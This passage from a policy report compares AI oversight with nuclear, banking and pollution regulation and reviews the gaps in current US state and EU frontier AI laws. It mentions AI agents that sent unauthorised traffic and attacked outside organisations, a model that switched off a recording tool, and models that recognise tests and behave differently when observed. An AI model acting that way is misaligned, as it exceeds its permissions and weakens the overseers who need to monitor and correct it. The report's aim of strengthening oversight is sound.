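Rost made all the ratings himself and offers the patterns as hypotheses for others to test. He also admits that he cannot tell from his six cases whether oversight is weaker because the AI is more capable or because the institutions are, since the most capable systems have some of the youngest and weakest institutions. The FDA had the fewest weaknesses of the five AI arrangements he compared, even though it oversees more complex technology than the courtroom software. Good institutions therefore seem to help, at least with today's medical devices.

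His limits are also less absolute than they sound. Airlines, banks and drug companies report on themselves, and their reports are useful because inspectors can check them against other evidence and because lying has consequences. Likewise, if a model recognises half of its tests, overseers can still learn something from the other half, or from records of its ordinary work. Each method becomes less useful as models become more opaque, but an overseer who uses several may still learn enough to act.

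### What an AI overseer could use

Much of the daily routine would transfer well to AI. An overseer could assign a team to each developer, rotate its members, collect figures every quarter and run horizontal reviews. It could also announce in advance how it will respond to a poor result, as the NRC does. That practice would have spared Anthropic and its customers much of the confusion of June 2026.

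An AI overseer could adapt some of the NRC's simpler indicators, but not its numerical estimates of accident risk, which depend on detailed knowledge of how a reactor can fail. The NRC can measure the reliability of a warning system, for example, without knowing the chance of a meltdown. An AI overseer could similarly measure a developer's controls instead of trying to score the safety of its models. It might plant harmless faults in the developer's systems and record how many the monitoring catches, or time how long staff take to halt a training run. If it used the NRC's boundaries, for illustration, a developer that caught 96 of 100 planted faults would be rated green, while one that caught 92 would be rated white and receive extra inspections.

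These figures would still be weak evidence of how well the controls would catch a fault that nobody had thought to plant. A developer might also train its monitoring to catch the usual test faults, so the overseer would have to keep inventing new ones. Even so, slow or unreliable controls are a clear reason for concern, however likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

Having inspectors live on site would matter less at an AI company than at a nuclear plant, since they would mostly see people at computers. The pace of change is a more serious difference. The NRC cut its inspections on the basis of 25 years of data from reactors whose basic designs had barely changed. A frontier model may be in use for less than a year before a more capable one replaces it, so a long run without accidents is weaker evidence about the next model. An AI overseer should be slower than the NRC to reduce its checks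 after a good record, and should restore them whenever a developer's models gain important new abilities.

Assigning 20 people to each of five developers would require a manageable team of 100. The NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* requests about $373 million and 1,276 full-time posts for overseeing operating reactors, or roughly $293,000 per post, including travel and outside contracts. At that rate, 100 people would cost about $29 million a year. Even if AI specialists cost five times as much, the total would be about $146 million, well under the $400 million a year that Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest in evaluation.

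## Does continuous oversight work better than occasional inspection?

A permanent team at each developer justifies its cost only if it finds faults sooner than an occasional inspector would, or makes the company more careful when such an inspector would be absent. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much sooner the team would find faults. Evidence about the effect on behaviour comes from banks, factories and other workplaces. These studies mostly compare more oversight with less, and none compares a permanent overseer with an annual inspector on the same budget.

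### How long a fault stays hidden

Suppose an overseer checks a company every *T* days, and each check has a probability *p* of finding a fault that is present. A fault can begin at any time between two checks, so on average it exists for *T*/2 days before the first one. That check may miss it. It takes 1/*p* checks on average to find the fault, and every check after the first adds another *T* days. The mean delay is therefore:

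*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

The table applies the formula to five schedules. The last column covers a model that a company uses internally for four months, with the fault present from the first day.

| Schedule | Chance that one check finds the fault | Mean delay | Chance of finding it within the four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 50% | 18 months | 17% |
| Yearly, very thorough | 90% | 223 days | 30% |
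| Monthly | 50% | 1.5 months | 94% |
| Weekly, light | 10% | 67 days | 83% |
| Daily, automated | 2% | 50 days | 91% |

The yearly inspector with an even chance of spotting the fault would miss it in five models out of six, usually because the company had replaced the model before the visit. Even a very thorough yearly inspection does much worse than a brief weekly check of the records. When *p*, the chance that a check finds the fault, is small, the average delay is close to *T* divided by *p*, where *T* is the time between checks. An overseer who checks ten times as often can therefore use a check that is nearly ten times less likely to find the fault, with almost no increase in the average delay. Some faults would last much longer than average, however. With the weekly check, about one in ten would still be undetected after 22 weeks.

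The formula assumes that each check is a new chance to find the fault, which is often untrue of light checks. An official who reads the same six figures every week will never find a problem that does not affect them. Suppose the weekly check has a 20% chance of finding half of all faults and no chance of finding the rest. Each check still has a 10% chance of finding a fault on average, but the weekly checks would find the detectable half in about a month and never find the others. Adding the thorough yearly inspection would uncover those in 223 days on average. This is the main reason bank and nuclear regulators combine frequent light checks, which catch visible problems quickly, with rare deep ones that look for problems the routine figures leave out.

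The formula also assumes that the company does not change its behaviour to suit the timetable.

### When companies know the timetable

Many of the stations that measure particle pollution in the United States operate only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates before each year begins. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used 13 years of satellite readings to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. Near 1,193 of these stations, the air contained 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days, about the same as the gap between weekdays and weekends.

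The gap exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual legal limit, but there was almost no gap when the air had recently been clean. Zou found no gap around stations that measured pollution every day. When 490 of the stations that measured every sixth day closed, the gap around them disappeared because pollution rose on the days they would have been running.

Local governments seem to have helped make the air cleaner on monitored days. The agency penalises counties with dirty air, and many local authorities issue warnings on high-pollution days that ask residents to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 of these warnings and found that authorities were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day.

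An AI developer could similarly leave its riskiest experiments until the second week of each quarter if it knew that evaluators would sample its activity logs in the first. Some models can recognise tests, so they may also act differently when observed.

Frequent but intermittent measurement can also reduce gaming. At stations that ran one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou saw signs that some of these areas still gamed the schedule. Surprise visits should also help, since nobody can prepare for an unknown date. But frequent checks may cost less than expected. The agency estimated in 1993 that a station cost about $21,000 a year to run one day in six and $41,000 to run every day, so six times as many readings cost only about twice as much. The costs of software that reads a developer's logs would probably follow a similar pattern,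 with most of the expense in building it.

### Banks with more supervision, and with almost none

Comparing closely supervised banks with others is difficult because supervisors spend most of their time on the banks that worry them. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, got around this by using the Federal Reserve's 12 districts, whose boundaries are more than a century old. Supervisors in each district concentrate on its largest banks, but the size of those banks varies widely. In December 2014, the largest bank in the St Louis district had $26 billion in assets, while the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. A medium-sized bank in St Louis could therefore get much more attention from supervisors than a bank of the same size in New York.

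Hirtle and colleagues used supervisors' time records to estimate that banks near the top of their district received more than twice the hours of supervision that their size, complexity and risk would predict. The researchers then matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts. The top-ranked banks had bad-loan ratios roughly 15% to 25% lower, and their earnings were steadier, especially in downturns. They were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

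All three economists worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, so they were evaluating their own institution. They also acknowledge that they could not measure the quality of supervision, or rule out that a leading local bank is careful because it has a more valuable business to protect. The comparison excluded the very largest banks, which most resemble frontier AI developers in their complexity, because they had no suitable match. Still, the result counts against the idea that close supervision must make companies less productive. Hirtle and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by Rezende and Wu that comes closer to testing the effect of frequency. In that study, banks that had to be examined more often made higher profits and lost less on their loans.

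An office move that weakened supervision also provides evidence. In September 1983, the body that supervised savings and loan associations in five states, from New Mexico to Mississippi, moved its headquarters from Little Rock to Dallas. These associations mainly lent money to home buyers, but Congress had recently allowed them to make riskier property loans. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. Two field supervisors remained for almost 500 associations. The move reduced supervision of the lenders without changing the rules they had to follow.

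Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, compared these lenders with associations in other districts. In a 2018 draft, they estimated that by the end of 1985 the loss of supervision had increased the lenders' risky property investments by an amount equal to about 7% of their total assets. Savings associations had an average net worth of only about 3.5% of assets, so modest losses on these investments could wipe many out. The affected lenders were more likely to fail, and their failures cost taxpayers more, partly because officials took longer to close the insolvent ones.

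The Texan oil boom and bust, the obvious alternative explanation, does not seem to fully explain the change. Lenders in Arkansas also took more risks than those in neighbouring Missouri, and neither state depended much on oil. Commercial banks in the same five states had a different supervisor and showed no similar change.

In early 1986, 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts came to the region for six weeks, and the rise in risky lending then stopped. Supporters of occasional inspection could reasonably cite this as a case where a short, intensive visit restored discipline. But the visit came more than two years late, after the bad loans had been made. The study also mainly compares ordinary supervision with almost none, so it gives a strong reason not to let an overseer's staff collapse but a weaker one to replace regular inspections with a permanent presence.

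### What an ordinary inspection can do

A single inspection can have a measurable effect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces in dangerous industries, which safety officials had picked at random for inspection, with 409 similar uninspected workplaces. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true fall in injuries could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 18%. The study found no sign that the inspected firms lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

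Although officials chose the inspected firms at random, the researchers did not know which other firms were in the draw, so they had to choose the comparison group themselves. The US Department of Labor therefore rates the evidence as moderate. It thinks the inspections were at least partly responsible for the improvement, but that other differences between the two groups may have contributed.

More frequent inspections do not always improve compliance much. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues persuaded an Indian environmental regulator to double its inspections at a group of factories and choose the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than those officials planned themselves.

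When the officials chose which plants to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year and those they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. Using a simulation based on a model of these choices, Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection chosen by officials cut pollution three times as much as a random one. The disappointing result for random visits is hard to dismiss because it comes from the experiment itself. The Californian inspections may have done better because the sample included only industries with many injuries, so inspectors were likely to find something worth fixing even on a random visit.

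For AI, this is evidence for giving supervisors the discretion that Wills wants. An overseer with 20 staff should probably send most of them to the internal models with the widest permissions and the worst record of alerts, rather than divide their time equally among a developer's projects. It should also make a few random checks in case it has misjudged the danger. Duflo and colleagues also found that the Indian officials used their information well but knew too little about which plants were polluting, so better monitoring would have improved their choices. Continuous data and occasional deep inspections are therefore partly complementary, because the data help officials decide where to inspect.

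### Silicon Valley Bank

Close supervision fails if nobody acts on the problems it finds. Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 its depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. When it closed, the bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, three times the average for similar banks (Federal Reserve Board, 2023).

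The Federal Reserve Board's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* recounts that in November 2021 supervisors found weaknesses in Silicon Valley Bank's plan for raising emergency cash. The bank had only partly fixed them when it failed 16 months later. Supervisors also missed some important problems. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's inspector general, found that they did not lower the bank's overall rating until August 2022 and should have looked much harder at how rising interest rates would affect its bonds. On 14 February 2023, less than four weeks before the bank failed, staff were due to brief the Board in Washington on the effects of rising rates, with specific reference to the bank.

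The review blames the bank's directors and managers first, then supervisors who did not understand how vulnerable the bank had become and did not make it fix the problems they had found. It also blames a policy shift after Congress loosened the banking rules in 2018, which it says lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. Michael Barr, who led the review, had taken charge of supervision only in July 2022, so its criticism of earlier policy deserves some caution. But the inspector general also criticised how supervisors had handled the bank.

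The inspector general found that supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth. A team accustomed to regional banks kept supervising it in much the same way as it expanded, and the handover to the large-bank team went badly. A young AI company could outgrow its overseer much faster than a bank can, because one successful training run may turn a minor developer into a frontier one.

The delay formula covers only the time until someone finds a fault. If that takes 1.5 months and the repair takes another 16, the public is exposed for 17.5 months, and even instant detection would cut that by less than a tenth. An overseer in this position would gain far more from setting a repair deadline, with a known penalty for missing it, than from checking more often.

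Silicon Valley Bank's failure shows what can happen when supervisors are reluctant to use their powers, but it does not show that supervision is generally useless. Supervisors usually keep their warnings confidential, so a bank that corrects a problem after a warning rarely makes the news. The averages in Hirtle and colleagues' study are therefore a better guide to supervision's normal effect.

### Regulatory capture

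Supervisors may hesitate because they have come to see things as the company does. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which an overseer gradually comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public.

Material capture works through money and careers. A supervisor who hopes for a well-paid job at a bank has a reason not to annoy it. Cultural capture can happen without such incentives. The law professor James Kwak argued in 2013 that officials are more easily persuaded by people they identify with, whose status they admire, or whom they know socially. A supervisor who talks to the same clever, confident engineers every day may start to take their assumptions for granted.

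Continuous supervision increases the risk of both forms because it puts officials in constant contact with the company and lets them decide what to pursue and what to drop. Much of this happens in confidence, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a decision is sensible, too lenient or too harsh. Discretion made the Indian inspectors more effective, but a captured inspector can abuse it.

The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks and bases examiners permanently in the offices of the largest ones. In a 2019 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the bank regulator could do more to guard against capture.

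The best experimental evidence concerns private auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. Duflo and three colleagues changed this arrangement for a random group of factories in a two-year trial, published in 2013. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the legal limit. The factories also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

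According to 3ie, a funder of development evaluations that supported the trial, Gujarat's pollution regulator responded by starting to change its rules to make audits independent. The trial introduced several changes together, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment and how much from the threat of a repeat measurement. A government that copied only one of these changes might get a smaller benefit.

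### Which remedies work?

Wills lists many ways to limit capture among public supervisors, including rotating staff at least every five years, moving them out of company offices, making them wait before taking a job in the industry, dividing the work among several agencies, and comparing one issue across many firms. The evidence for these measures is uneven, and for one it suggests the opposite effect.

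Moving supervisors further from firms might reduce cultural capture, but it may also deprive them of useful information. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* examines what happened after an American bank regulator closed some of its field offices. The banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks in the same place at the same time, which raised their risk of failure. Local supervisors may have been too friendly, but they also knew things missing from the banks' official figures, and losing that knowledge appears to have done more harm than any friendliness had. Even if presence on site matters less at an AI developer, an agency that withdrew its staff to avoid capture could end up relying on whatever the company chose to send.

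Dividing the work among agencies has a better record, provided the company cannot choose its overseer. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) studied banks that state and federal supervisors examined in turn on a fixed schedule. The federal supervisors lowered ratings about twice as often, so the rotation exposed leniency that a single agency could have hidden. The banks adapted by postponing fixing problems until the stricter examiners were due. A 2011 study by Rezende, cited by Hirtle and colleagues, found that banks that changed supervisors by switching between state and national charters typically received a better rating from the new one. An AI law that let developers choose among competing overseers could likewise encourage them to look for a lenient one.

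Waiting periods delay job moves between regulators and industry, but it is unclear how much harm these moves do. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) traced the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. If banks were rewarding leniency, one would expect more to leave when enforcement was weak. Banks may instead want people who understand strict rules. A long waiting period could then deter good applicants while preventing little corruption. This would be a serious problem in AI, where public agencies already struggle to hire.

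The evidence on rotation is mostly indirect. The six-week visit of 1986 suggests that newcomers can be effective without knowing a company well, although Kandrac and Schlusche think they might have achieved more with such knowledge. Frequent rotation would lose that knowledge. A sensible compromise would be to replace part of each team every year and have outsiders repeat a sample of its work. Repeat measurements were part of the package that worked in Gujarat, and they help detect honest mistakes as well as capture.

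### How far does this carry over to AI?

No comparable study of AI developers exists, and one would be hard to produce. The researchers above all had a measure of the outcome that did not depend entirely on the overseer, such as injury claims, bad loans or satellite readings. Nobody has an equivalent measure of how close an AI company came to a catastrophe. There are also only five or six frontier developers, too few to yield a result similar to that of Levine and colleagues, who needed 818 workplaces to detect a 9.4% fall in injuries and still had a wide margin of error.

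The findings about incentives should carry over to AI better than the estimates of how much supervision reduces risk. AI developers, like companies in any industry, have a reason to prepare for a predictable inspection, and their auditors have a reason to please a client who can replace them. The risk estimates depend more on the supervisors' skill. Bank examiners know what a bad loan looks like, whereas OpenAI's engineers needed about two months to understand their agents' unauthorised traffic. Until AI overseers get better at interpreting such signs, more frequent checks will bring a smaller benefit than they do in banking.

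Researchers could still learn a good deal by running experiments inside companies. A large developer runs thousands of training and evaluation jobs, so an overseer could choose some at random for close review and see whether staff handled later faults faster in those jobs than in others. It could also copy Zou's method by comparing the permissions staff gave to models on review days and on other days. This comparison would require records the company had not prepared for the review, such as automatic logs from its data centres.

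Planting harmless faults would give a direct estimate of *p*. If reviewers found 6 out of 60 in a weekly check, the best estimate would be 10%, with a mean delay of 67 days. But with so few trials, the true figure could easily be as low as 5% or as high as 20%, so the mean delay could be anywhere from one to four and a half months. Several hundred trials would narrow the range considerably, but the estimate would apply only to faults like the planted ones.

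The Gujarat trial has the most immediate application. Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own external auditor, much as Gujarat's factories did before the trial. Anthropic likewise chose the evaluators who work inside it, although METR, unlike Accenture, does not accept payment from AI companies. A central fund could pay auditors, who could be assigned at random from a qualified list and have a sample of their findings retested, without first agreeing how to measure a model's safety. The main obstacle is the shortage of auditors, since random assignment achieves little if only two or three organisations can do the work.

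## How much ongoing oversight do current laws require?

Bank and nuclear supervisors combine frequent light checks with occasional deep ones, but current AI laws require little of either. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce those rules until a year later. The United States has no equivalent federal law, and Executive Order 14409 relies on voluntary testing.

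The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S.8828* (2026), which contains the final RAISE Act, use almost identical definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois's law closely follows both. The EU's strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how companies can comply, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies.

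### What triggers each duty

| Trigger | Duty | Law | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Follow the company's published safety framework | California, New York, Illinois | None | At all times | California: $1 million per violation. New York: $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat. Illinois: fines |
| Continuous | Let safety staff report dangers without punishment | California | State or federal officials, or managers | At all times | Court orders and legal fees |
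| Continuous | Assess and reduce systemic risks; keep the model secure | EU | AI Office, on request | While the model is on the market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Periodic | Summarise risks from internal use | California | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on the company's own reasonable schedule | $1 million |
| Periodic | Summarise risks from internal use | New York | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | $1 million, then $3 million |
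| Periodic | Summarise risks from internal use | Illinois | Emergency management agency | Regularly | Fines |
| Periodic | File a statement of owners and contacts | New York | The same financial services office | Every two years, or after a material change | $1,000 a day |
| Periodic | Undergo an independent audit | Illinois | Auditor, with rules on publishing results | Yearly from 2028 | Fines |
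| Periodic | Update the risk report on the most capable models | EU Code | AI Office | Every six months | The EU fine, if the company also breaks the Act |
| Training | Give notice that a model will pass the computing threshold | EU | Commission | Two weeks | The EU fine |
| Release | Publish a transparency report | California, New York, Illinois | The public | Before or at release | The state fines above |
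| Release | Submit a risk report on the model | EU Code | AI Office | Before or at release | The EU fine, if the company also breaks the Act |
| Incident | Report a critical safety incident | California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if life is in imminent danger | $1 million |
| Incident | Report a critical safety incident | New York | The same financial services office | 72 hours; 24 hours to a suitable authority if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million |
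| Incident | Report a critical safety incident | Illinois | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Fines |
| Incident | Report a serious incident | EU | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | The EU fine |

The laws place continuous duties on companies but don't require officials to check continuously that they comply. A developer must follow its safety framework every day, but the law firm Akerman notes that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that it does. The EU's requirement to notify officials of a large model is the only duty in the table that begins during training. Officials learn from the notice that the model exists, but not how it behaves.

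### What the states learn

A safety framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased models from theft, and handles a model that gets round human oversight during internal use. The company decides what to promise on each subject. It can weaken a promise later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The quarterly summaries are the closest that California and New York come to regular oversight of internal deployment. But companies only have to summarise "any assessment" of the risk, so a company that made no assessment in a quarter may have nothing to send.

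New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's and can start earlier. California gives a company 15 days from when it discovers the incident. New York gives it 72 hours, which can begin as soon as the company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't gain time by putting off its conclusion. Even New York's rule might not have helped in May 2026, when OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic that nobody understood, because lawyers could argue for a long time about whether that was enough for a reasonable belief.

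California's special whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as a programmer who happens to notice a fault, may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. The RAISE Act has no equivalent section.

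New York's new office could become the most active state overseer. Large developers pay its running costs and must have a current disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The office can also write rules, including extra reporting requirements, so it could probably ask for more detailed figures on internal use without a new law. For now, the statement lists owners, addresses and contacts, but not individual models.

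The state fines are small relative to revenue. Only developers with revenue above $500 million a year can face them, so a $1 million fine is always less than 0.2% of revenue. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents under the state laws, but neither California's act nor New York's sets a fine if they don't.

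### Illinois's audits

Illinois is the third state to pass a frontier AI safety law and the first to require an independent audit every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The act applies from January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audits start a year later. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists requirements for auditors' access, record-keeping and publishing the results.

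An audit by an outsider with a right to see records is a real improvement on a company's own summary. But according to Akerman, the audit is meant to check whether developers follow their stated protocols, so a company with a vague or undemanding framework could pass easily, while one that promised a great deal might fail. The audits will also be too infrequent to catch many short-lived faults. In the earlier calculation, a yearly check with an even chance of spotting a fault caught it in only about one in six models used internally for four months.

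### Europe's powers and the research exemption

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that California's reports on released models are public, while the EU's equivalents go directly to regulators. A confidential report can contain more detail, but outsiders cannot check it for mistakes.

The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the type of harm. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that no deadline obviously applies when a model misbehaves without causing measurable harm. In the incident it covers, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a disused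 website over two months. Outside researchers found the posts, and the Commission has not disclosed when OpenAI filed its report.

The AI Office's main advantage over the states is that it can question companies at any time. Companies must answer a formal request, and they risk a fine if they ignore a second one. The Commission can also test models itself, order changes and, as a last resort, take a model off the market. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, covers how companies must provide access for these tests and how officials choose independent experts to help.

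California's act gives its emergency office no general right to demand further information. New York's office can send inquiries to a named contact at each company, though the act sets no specific fine for an unhelpful reply.

The AI Office has 140 staff, of whom 40 work on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Assigning 20 people to each of five frontier developers would take 100, well over the 40 available, who also have many smaller companies to supervise. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three campaign groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results.

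### The Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. Henning reports in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that it asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies received requests of some kind in this round. Many of the requests were about copyright.

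Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' attacks on outside organisations before the public knew of them. Both later supplied documents voluntarily. The AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to The Next Web's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (October 2026). On 9 October the Commission also convened a special meeting of its panel of scientific advisers. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists the subjects as loss of control, whether people can still monitor new models, and recursive self-improvement.

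Uuk's newsletter of 24 November says the Commission requested more information on how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the two companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This question concerns future models as much as past incidents, and a standing overseer should ask such questions before anything goes wrong.

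*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

The investigations may fail because the AI Act exempts research, and its duties for models with systemic risk begin when a company places the model on the market. OpenAI has said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model it never released. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts doubted in October that the law extends that far. If the experts are right, Europe's strongest enforcement powers do not cover the stage at which the most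 serious known incident of 2026 took place.

Because the Commission had a standing office with existing powers, it could demand answers without passing a new law or using one meant for another purpose, as the US government did with export controls. But its questions about the incidents depended on what the companies disclosed. Any formal investigation will begin at least seven months after OpenAI's engineers first saw the traffic.

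### Which developers the laws cover

New York and Illinois use essentially the same thresholds as SB 53, which are 10^26 operations for a frontier developer and revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties, including the safety framework and the summaries of internal use. The EU presumes systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the Commission can also classify models trained with less compute as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as their abilities or number of users.

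Laws could also use research spending to decide which companies to cover. Before its 2026 amendment, the RAISE Act covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan have suggested using annual spending on AI research and development to identify the companies that need oversight.

These tests can give very different results. The table shows five invented companies that all sell their models in Europe, and uses $1 billion a year as an example spending threshold.

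| Company | Revenue | AI research spending | Largest training run | State laws | EU systemic-risk rules | $1 billion spending test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $20 billion | $10 billion | 2 × 10^26 | Full duties | Covered | Covered |
| Large developer with more efficient methods | $20 billion | $10 billion | 6 × 10^25 | No duties | Covered | Covered |
| Well-funded start-up | $50 million | $2 billion | 3 × 10^26 | Lighter duties | Covered | Covered |
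| Small developer with an exceptional method | $30 million | $80 million | 8 × 10^24 | No duties | Covered only if the Commission adds it | Not covered |
| Supermarket chain with its own chatbot | $100 billion | $50 million | 10^22 | No duties | Not covered | Not covered |

Revenue alone is a poor test because it would put a high-revenue supermarket under the strictest rules and leave out a low-revenue start-up. Computing power is a better guide to a model's abilities and is easy to define, and a company can estimate it before training starts.

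Computing power is becoming a less reliable way to decide which models need oversight. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic reports that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some at the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Under California's definitions, these are not frontier models. If Anthropic has trained even one model above that threshold, it still counts as a frontier developer and needs a framework. But California's law requires transparency reports, incident reports and internal-use summaries only for models above the threshold. It encourages, but does not require, companies to report incidents with smaller ones. Anthropic publishes system cards with its releases anyway, and could stop doing so for most of these models without breaking this law.

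Better methods will make the problem worse by reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability. If they cut it by two thirds each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, barely above the EU threshold, and 3.7 × 10^24 a year later, below it. Lowering the thresholds would cover these models again, along with many that are well behind the frontier. The state laws also don't specify whether to count the computing a company uses when an older model writes training data for a new one.

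By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions needed to keep it focused on the most advanced models. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. The legislature must then pass any change, which could take longer than a model stays in use.

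### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover the company instead of each model, and the events of 2026 support their view. Many of the failures in the Hugging Face incident were in OpenAI's network restrictions, monitoring and response to warnings. Those weaknesses would have been dangerous with any sufficiently capable model, whether or not it had crossed a computing threshold. A developer may also use many internal versions of a model at once, and applying a rule to each model first requires establishing where one ends and the next begins. A law that covers the company can require it to list all the models it uses and what they have permission to do.

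A spending test would also stay useful longer than a computing test. If better methods let a company train the same model for a third of the price, the company would probably spend the savings on more research and so remain above the threshold.

The most serious objection to a spending test is that it would miss a small company with an exceptional method, like the one in the table, which might still produce dangerous abilities. Spending is also hard for outsiders to verify, and a company could reclassify some AI research as ordinary product development. It could also split the work among several businesses, although the state laws already add affiliates' revenue together to prevent a similar trick. Finally, a large company that does a lot of harmless AI research would have to comply with rules that weren't written for that kind of work.

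A law could select companies by spending or revenue, then concentrate on their models with the most dangerous abilities or widest permissions. It could also cover any other developer whose model performed well enough on a test of dangerous abilities, as Executive Order 14409 does for hacking. SB 53 already reserves its main duties for large companies, but it limits most of the reports to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Requiring those reports for a large developer's most capable models, regardless of computing power, would close the law's biggest gap without extending it to more companies.

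### Between one report and the next

Suppose all four laws were fully in force for the model that started training in January, switched off a recording tool in July and went on sale in October, and that the model was large enough for all four to apply.

The Commission might hear in January that a large model was on the way. The company would then have no duty to tell officials how the model behaved during its five months of training. At the end of June, the states could receive a summary of the risks from internal use, based on whatever assessment the company had made. Officials might first learn of the July fault from the next summary, at the end of September, if the company chose to mention it. The auditor from Illinois might not arrive until the following year.

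In the meantime, the company could give the model access to more of its systems, let it write the code that trains its successor, or leave serious alerts unexplained for weeks. If any of this broke the company's own framework, it would be illegal, but officials would have no routine way to find out. If the framework allowed it, the company would have nothing to report until the next summary. If the company had trained the model with 6 × 10^25 operations, the three states would not be entitled to any report on it.

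## Who should run the oversight?

Closing the gaps in current law would require both extra reporting duties and somebody to read the reports, check them and act on them. During 2026, academics, politicians and AI companies proposed four candidates for this job: a public agency, an industry-run body, licensed private verifiers and an international organisation.

### A public agency

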